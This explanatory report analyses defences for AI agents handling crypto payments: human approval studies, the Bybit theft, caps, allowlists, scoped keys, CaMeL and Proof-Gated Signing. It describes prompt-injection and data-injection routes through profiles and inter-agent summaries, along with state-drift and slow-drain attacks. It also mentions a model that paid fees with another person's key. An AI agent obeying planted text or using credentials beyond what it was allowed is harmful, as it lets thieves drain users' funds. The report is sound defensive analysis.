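Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know which requests are harmful. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed people simulated wallet requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared different approval screens. Anthropic hired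 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful request | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Duan | 30, mostly experienced wallet users | A phishing signature | 40% |
| Yan | 34, asked about every action | Actions outside the assigned task | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Actions that broke the user's instructions | 55% |
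| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | Same | 24% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command | 86% |

The wallet users could barely tell good requests from bad. Of the 30, 12 would have signed the phishing request, and only 14 would have signed a routine login to a well-known marketplace. In a separate survey of 50 people, Qin and Duan found that 78% check the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few look at the details that determine what a contract may do. In a trial with 128 people, those who saw plain-language explanations with risk warnings identified risky signatures more accurately and reported less mental effort.

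Yan's participants faced 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested. In the group asked about every action, about a third approved $12 of travel insurance and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass. A second group first set standing rules and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet 19 of the 31 who were asked about the lounge pass approved it. Some may have wanted the pass because the money was imaginary, but fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers.

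The content of the approval prompt seems to matter more. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text leads the agent to put raw invoice data in the file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, which looks harmless. The best approval screen repeated the user's original instruction and stated that the file contained the raw data. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The best screen's further reduction to 24.2% could be due to chance.

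Better screens also lengthened the median decision from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than real users would be.

Anthropic's test is more realistic in that respect, since the dangerous command appeared among ordinary ones. The testers caught only about 17% of such commands early in a session, when they were fresh, and fatigue reduced that to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no money at stake, though, and a shell command is harder to judge than a request to send 5,000 USDC. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in how human and automated review compared.

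In the same data, the model let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding a person to the model therefore reduced the share missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers alone missed 86.4%, so adding the model to a person helped far more. If the testers had done as well on the model's misses as on the other commands, they would have caught about 17 of them, so the commands the model missed also seem to have been harder for people.

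Large payments differ from coding commands, so these figures may not justify leaving the person out. The user knows whether they owe anyone 5,000 USDC, and a model may not. A thief can also practise on a copy of the model until an attack works, which they can't do with a particular user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems. None of these experiments tested people on rare, large payments of their own money, which is the case that matters most for Buterin's rule.

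### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept much of its ether in a multisignature wallet, which moves money only when several people sign. The wallet used software from a company called Safe. According to *RiskTagger* (2025), attackers broke into Safe's cloud systems on 19 February 2025 and altered the code of the web page where customers approve transactions. Two days later, Bybit's signers used the page for what looked like a routine transfer.

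A wallet of this kind can hold its money in one contract and take its rules from another. The transaction the signers actually signed replaced the contract containing the rules with the attackers' code, as *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains. The attackers then used functions in that code to take about 401,000 ether and several related tokens. Estimates of the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

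The signatures were valid and the cryptography worked. According to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), auditors had checked the wallet's contract but not the approval page. The study attributes 70.8% of crypto losses in 2025 to attacks on people and their keys, though a single theft of this size has a large effect on that figure. It traces the deception to targeted phishing of the signers, while *RiskTagger* and *Intent-Bound Authorization* trace it to the altered page.

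Requiring several signatures didn't help because the signers all relied on the same page. If three people each independently miss 10% of bad transactions, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if one false screen deceives all of them, the second and third signatures add no protection. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) lists the lack of an independent check of the transaction before approval among the weaknesses. An AI reviewer that read the same page would have had the same weakness.

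European payment rules require a customer's approval code to be specific to one amount and one payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. A blockchain signature already has this property, but Bybit's signers lacked a trustworthy description of what the transaction would do. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* proposes that independent signers each decode the exact data and compare its effects with the intended withdrawal.

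Buterin's local light client follows a similar principle, because an altered web page can't change what the client reports, though malware on the user's computer still could. In his Singapore talk in October, Buterin said the security problem would eventually extend to the hardware, FintecDaily reported.

### Payments too small to confirm

One objection is that an agent that keeps asking for permission isn't autonomous. Anthropic made this complaint about its own product in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, because users couldn't start a large task and walk away. People also find ways around the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points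 out that users who keep approving by hand may do so out of habit or fatigue rather than trust.

Confirming every tiny payment is impractical. Crapis and Buterin give the example of a user who deposits 10 USDC to pay for 10,000 requests to an Ethereum data service. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median time for an ordinary prompt was 16 seconds. At that rate, confirming all 10,000 requests would take about 45 hours.

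The approval rule can depend on the amount and the recipient. The user confirms the 10 USDC deposit once and none of the 10,000 requests. A three-cent search from a new seller needs no prompt, but it counts towards the daily allowance. A monthly rent payment of $2,000 could go through under a standing approval for the landlord's address and that amount, while $2,000 to a stranger would need approval from both the user and the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends a similar combination of spending caps, approved recipients and thresholds for human approval, most of which the wallet can enforce automatically.

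The agent must not be able to loosen these rules itself, or planted text could make it raise the limit and then pay. *AESP* (2026) describes a design in which a person must authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions, in some cases with a fingerprint or similar check.

The amount is also a poor guide to the risk of some transactions. Bybit's signers approved a transaction that changed who controlled the wallet, and the money left afterwards. Signing a permission for someone else to withdraw tokens later doesn't immediately reduce the balance either. A wallet that required approval only for transfers above $100 would let both through, so a person should have to approve these transactions whatever the amount.

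## Can a wallet limit the damage a misled agent does?

A wallet can limit the damage if the agent can't access the private key, because the wallet can then refuse a transaction no matter what text led the agent to propose it. Simple limits stop the theft in Buterin's example, in which the agent sends away all 5,000 USDC, but they handle payments to new recipients badly. A more elaborate guard, Proof-Gated Signing, prevented 93.6% of the harmful scenarios in a test that its author designed. None of these defences can establish that a payment within the rules is the one the user wanted.

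### Keeping the key away from the agent

Ghosh assumes that an attacker can write anything the agent reads, so the agent may propose any transaction. On that assumption, it hardly matters how often the model resists planted text. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, which presents a software kit for agents that use Ethereum, takes the same approach. The part of the kit that enforces spending limits receives only the proposed transaction, not the prompt, so planted text can't change how it applies those limits.

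The limits are useless if the agent can sign without them. In its March letter, Consensys asked NIST to distinguish between agents with unrestricted control of a key and agents with limited permissions that the owner can revoke. LambdaClass writes that an agent can't get around its kit's limits by loading other code. That is true if the agent can use only the kit's tools, but an agent that can run programs on the machine where the key is stored could sign with other software. The OpenAI model that paid its fees with another person's key shows that an agent may do this even without an attacker.

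### Spending caps

A cap limits how much can leave the wallet in one transaction or over a period. LambdaClass's kit keeps running totals for the past hour, day and week, so a thousand small payments reach the limit just as one large payment would. It can also keep a minimum balance in the wallet, and it stops all payments once the agent has spent a set share of the starting balance, half by default.

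A cap of $100 a day blocks the transfer of 5,000 USDC. But if planted text only replaces Alice's address, the thief still receives the 10 USDC. An attacker who guesses the cap can ask for $90 instead. Because the cap doesn't check recipients, it also lets the user pay Alice for the first time without preparation.

A cap also has to count approvals, since they don't reduce the balance until someone uses them. Circle, which offers wallets for agents, counts an approval at its full amount as soon as the agent submits it. But its caps cover only USDC and EURC, the company's euro token, so they wouldn't protect a user's ether.

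### Allowlists

An allowlist of recipients blocks a payment of any size to the thief. It also blocks the intended payment if the user has never paid Alice before. The user then has to add her, and ordinary code rather than the agent should look up her address. Otherwise the thief's address may end up on the list under Alice's name, and the allowlist will let through all later payments to it.

It also matters which address the list checks. To send USDC, a wallet calls the USDC contract and puts Alice's address in the data of the call. A list that checks only the contract would allow this call for any recipient. Circle has separate rules for contracts and recipients, and warns that allowing the USDC contract also allows approvals to any spender unless a recipient rule forbids it. Circle's rules don't cancel approvals the user granted earlier, and a spender can use those without going through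 Circle.

### Keys with limited powers

The user can also give the agent a second key that works only for certain transactions. LambdaClass describes a key that works for one hour and can sign for up to 0.1 ether, only to named contracts and for a limited number of transactions. A smart-contract wallet can enforce such limits on the blockchain, so someone who takes over the agent's computer can't remove them.

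In the alice.eth example, the user could create a key that allows one transfer of at most 10 USDC to Alice's address. This stops both versions of the theft and still permits a first payment, because creating the key approves the recipient. The key resembles a signed AP2 mandate, except that the wallet enforces it. But the user has to choose the recipient and the amount when creating the key, which leaves little for the agent to do. Limited keys make more sense for repeated tasks, such as buying data from one seller for a month.

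Cobo's *Spend limits* describes limits that nobody can change once the agent's mandate takes effect, so planted text can't make the agent raise them. The wallet checks every operation against these limits.

### Simulation and a second model

A simulation can reveal effects that a cap on transfers might miss, such as a change of ownership. The wallet needs a rule to act on the result automatically. In the alice.eth case, the rule could be that no more than 10 USDC may leave the wallet. This would stop the large theft but not a payment of 10 USDC to the wrong address.

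The blockchain can also change between the simulation and the real transaction, which Ghosh calls "state drift". An attacker can worsen the price by trading just before the user, replace the code of a contract they control, or raise a token's transfer fee. A simple payment in USDC is not very exposed to this, but a swap is.

A reviewing model can compare the transaction with the user's request. Ghosh tested Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer in 120 scenarios, half of them harmful. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks whether or not it saw a simulation, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3%.

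The simulation helped the model stop some attacks but made it miss others. With it, the model caught all five fake trading pools instead of one, and let through 98% of honest scenarios instead of 85%. But the model also approved all five swaps on a pool whose owner later replaced the code, up from two of five, because the simulation had looked harmless. A wallet that shows its reviewer a simulation should also show which contracts can still change.

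The model was better at noticing risk before any harm had happened. Without the simulation, it flagged all five large swaps that set no minimum price, which left them open to an attacker who trades first. It also rejected every honest swap with the same flaw.

The table applies these defences to alice.eth.

| Defence | 5,000 USDC to the thief | 10 USDC to the thief | First honest payment of 10 USDC to Alice |
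|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $100 a day | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recipient allowlist without Alice | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Key for one payment of 10 USDC to Alice's address | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Simulation, with a rule that at most 10 USDC may leave | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reviewing model | Probably blocked | Uncertain | Probably allowed |

### Keeping planted text away from the planner

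CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works inside the agent. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or a price, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

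For "send 10 USDC to alice.eth", the program would look up the address and send 10 USDC to it. The privileged model writes the program before the agent loads Alice's profile, so text in the profile can't add another transfer. The program might use the quarantined model to check whether the profile belongs to the right Alice. Planted text could then change the result, but this would only affect which of the program's existing steps run.

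The attacker can still supply a false value. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever price Alice's profile lists, planted text can set the price at 5,000 USDC. The rules are meant to catch this. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text.

That rule would also stop the agent from paying an ordinary invoice. It would block the payment to alice.eth too if the developer treated everything from ENS as untrusted. The developer could instead trust the address record and distrust the profile, since programs fetch them separately. The user could then pay Alice even if they had never paid her before, because the rule depends only on where the address came from.

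Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole program before any tool runs. If a sequence of steps would break a rule, the privileged model receives a description of the problem and can try to repair the program. An unsafe plan therefore fails before the agent pays for part of the task.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with "comparable task performance". Later tests also found that it stopped nearly all attacks, but with a much larger drop in task performance.

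In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that a program improved after each failure. With CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded on any model, and none succeeded in the banking tasks, which are the closest to a wallet's work. But on four of the five models, CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40.4% of tasks instead of 70.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed six of 16 banking tasks instead of 15.

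A newer defence called ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 59.6% of tasks with ROPE and 26.3% with CaMeL. Of the improved attacks, 4.4% succeeded against ROPE and none against CaMeL. Several of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed ROPE.

Ma and colleagues also found that precise requests are safer. On GPT-4o-mini without any defence, a standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text said. Typing "send 10 USDC to alice.eth" is therefore less risky than typing "do what Alice's message asks".

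In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on tasks that several agents share. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures occurred because the program must be finished before the agent sees any data. If an invoice turns out to require an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can't unless the program allowed for it.

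In a separate benchmark, CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this evidence, adding CaMeL would make it complete fewer tasks without making it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5, and their warning is worth taking seriously because trained attackers broke Claude Opus 5.

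The attacks that still worked all passed through a second agent. For example, one agent might read Alice's profile and send a summary to another agent that makes payments. The payment agent treats the summary as its user's request, so any text planted in it reaches the privileged model. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. After that change, no attack succeeded, but the share of completed tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

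Attackers can also plant false data instead of commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which the agent keeps doing the user's task but mistakes the attacker's text for trusted information, such as the name of a message's author. According to the paper, having the agent plan before it reads doesn't prevent this. The quarantined model in CaMeL can also extract a false value, so a wallet still needs its own limits.

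### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Proof-Gated Signing, which Ghosh published in September 2026, is meant to deal with state drift. The money is in a smart-contract wallet, and a program called the guard holds the signing key. The agent sends each proposed transaction to the guard, which takes four steps.

First, it simulates the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records the changes in the wallet's balances, permissions and ownership of contracts.

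It then compares these effects with the owner's policy. Money may go to an ordinary account only if its owner is on the list of payees, and only up to that payee's cap. No untrusted account may keep permission to withdraw tokens, the wallet must still own its contracts, and tokens without a known price may not move in or out. There is also a limit on the loss:

L ≤ sV + f

L is the value that left the wallet, minus the value that came in and any payments to listed payees. V is the value that the wallet sent out, not counting those payments. The owner sets s, a percentage, and f, a fixed sum. In the tests, s was 3% and f was $25, so a swap of $10,000 could lose at most

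0.03 × $10,000 + $25 = $325

The policy leaves room for trading fees and small price movements. A session budget also limits total losses, to $5,000 in the tests. Because market prices are uncertain, the guard uses a solver, a program that searches for values that meet given conditions, to look for prices within 0.5% of the current ones at which the transaction would break the policy. If it finds any, the guard refuses to sign.

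In the third step, the guard derives conditions for the real transaction. The wallet may not send more than it did in the simulation, and must receive at least 99% of what it received there. If ether costs $2,500 and the simulated swap turns 10,000 USDC into 3.98 ether, the wallet must receive at least 3.94 ether. The solver checks that every outcome meeting the conditions also satisfies the policy. At the worst prices in the range, this swap would lose about $249, which is within the limit.

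Finally, the guard signs the transaction together with its conditions. The wallet records its balances, carries out the transaction and checks the conditions in a single operation on the blockchain. If any condition fails, the wallet cancels the whole transaction and the user loses only the network fee. For example, if an attacker has moved the price so that the swap would bring in 3.5 ether, the user keeps the 10,000 USDC.

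In the alice.eth example, the guard refuses to send anything to the thief's ordinary account because it isn't on the list, and it refuses a first payment to Alice for the same reason. Once she is on the list, a payment of 10 USDC counts as a loss of zero. Her cap then matters, because whoever controls alice.eth could use planted text to raise the amount. In the tests, the payee named Alice had a cap of $20,000, which would have let all 5,000 USDC go to her.

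### The test on 260 scenarios

Ghosh wrote 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of honest activity and ran each ten times with different amounts, for 140 harmful and 120 honest scenarios. The wallet held about $1.85 million in test assets. A scenario counted as harmful if, without a defence, value reached the attacker, value was destroyed, or the wallet lost ownership of its vault.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios passed | Total taken or destroyed |
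|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without conditions on the real transaction | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Proof-Gated Signing's advantage over simulation came almost entirely from the 50 scenarios with state drift. Simulation missed all 50, and the allowlist missed 40 because those attacks used contracts or tokens on the list. With Proof-Gated Signing, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, the attacker could read the conditions in advance but found no profitable way to trade within them.

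Because Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, the 93.6% figure doesn't estimate how well the guard would do against real thieves, as he acknowledges. The ten versions of each attack are also very similar, so the results for each kind of attack are more informative. The guard stopped 13 of the 14 kinds completely and mostly failed against the last. An independent audit of an early draft found a flaw that let a token's owner take some of a payment through fees. Ghosh fixed the flaw and added that attack to the test.

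The 97.5% approval rate for honest activity has a similar weakness, because all the honest payments went to people already on the list. A test with first-time recipients would have had a lower rate. The guard refused three honest transactions, all of them large swaps. In longer sessions, 183 of 200 honest transactions went through, and the session budget blocked nine because ordinary trading costs had used it up.

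The extra checks took about 0.16 seconds and, at the median, added 46% to the computation the network charges for. With ether at $2,500 and a moderate network fee, Ghosh put the added cost at $1.03. That is trivial for a $10,000 swap but about a tenth of a 10 USDC payment, so small payments are better made on a network with lower fees.

### What Proof-Gated Signing misses

In the attack that mostly succeeded, a slow drain, a misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps in the attacker's trading pool and lost about 1.8% each time, a loss small enough for the policy to allow. The session budget stopped the drain after losses of $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. Because the budget resets each session, an attacker could return the next day. A rolling weekly or monthly limit would be a sensible addition.

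The budget also has to suit the amount in the wallet. A limit of $5,000 is about 0.3% of the money in the test, but it is everything the user in the alice.eth example owns. The same share of that user's 5,000 USDC would be less than $14.

The published rules also seem to leave a gap for small payments. The payee list covers ordinary accounts, but a thief can receive money in a smart-contract wallet, where only the loss limit applies. An agent could send $25 there and get nothing in return, because the rule allows a loss of up to $25.75 on that payment. Two hundred such payments would use up the whole session budget. Applying the payee list to all direct transfers would close this gap.

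Off-chain signatures bypass the guard. Some tokens let an owner grant permission to withdraw them by signing a message, which someone else later submits to the blockchain. The agent never proposes a transaction, so there is nothing to simulate. The wallet must check these messages separately or refuse to sign them.

The guard doesn't protect assets it doesn't track, such as digital collectibles. It also depends on the owner's policy and its price data being right. If the thief's address is on the payee list, the guard will correctly find that a payment to the thief follows the rules. It blocks deposits into real bridges as well as fake ones, so an owner who wants to use bridges has to list the real ones, and the protection then depends on that list being accurate.

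### What wallet products offered in late 2026

Wallet companies mostly offer the simpler defences. Circle lets users set limits per transaction, day, week and month, and requires an emailed code to change them. Without custom limits, an agent can transfer up to 100 USDC a month. Lists of permitted recipients and contracts are optional.

MetaMask's agent wallet became generally available on 6 August 2026, according to Evercode Lab. MetaMask's *Trading modes* compares the wallet's two settings. Guard Mode combines the 24-hour limit with lists of permitted networks, addresses and recipients. The user must approve anything outside these rules and any increase in the limit. Beast Mode, for users who want fewer interruptions, only scans for known threats.

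| Wallet setting | 5,000 USDC to the thief | First payment of 10 USDC to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, default limit only | Blocked | Allowed |
| MetaMask, Guard Mode | Needs the user's approval | Needs the user's approval |
| MetaMask, Beast Mode | Allowed unless the scan flags it | Allowed unless the scan flags it |

Guard Mode is the better choice for someone with 5,000 USDC in the wallet, even though it brings back the approval step that Zeng wanted to replace. Both modes apply only when MetaMask's servers handle the signing, so users who supply their own key don't get these limits.

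Coinbase's agent wallets limit spending per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They also keep private keys in protected hardware, away from the model, and screen transactions, but don't require a person to approve each one, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*. Coinbase's session limit has the same weakness as the one in Ghosh's test if an attacker can wait for the next session.

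MetaMask's checks may include a simulation, but they run before the transaction. If a contract's owner replaces its code after the check, the simulation no longer shows what the transaction will do. MetaMask does try to protect trades from attackers who trade first, which is one common reason the outcome differs from the simulation.

It also covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that passed its checks. This could help an ordinary user more than a slightly better filter would, since $10,000 is more than the example wallet holds. But a transfer to a thief's new address might pass the scan because nobody has reported the address yet, and the user would have to check whether the terms cover a payment that the wallet made exactly as the agent requested.
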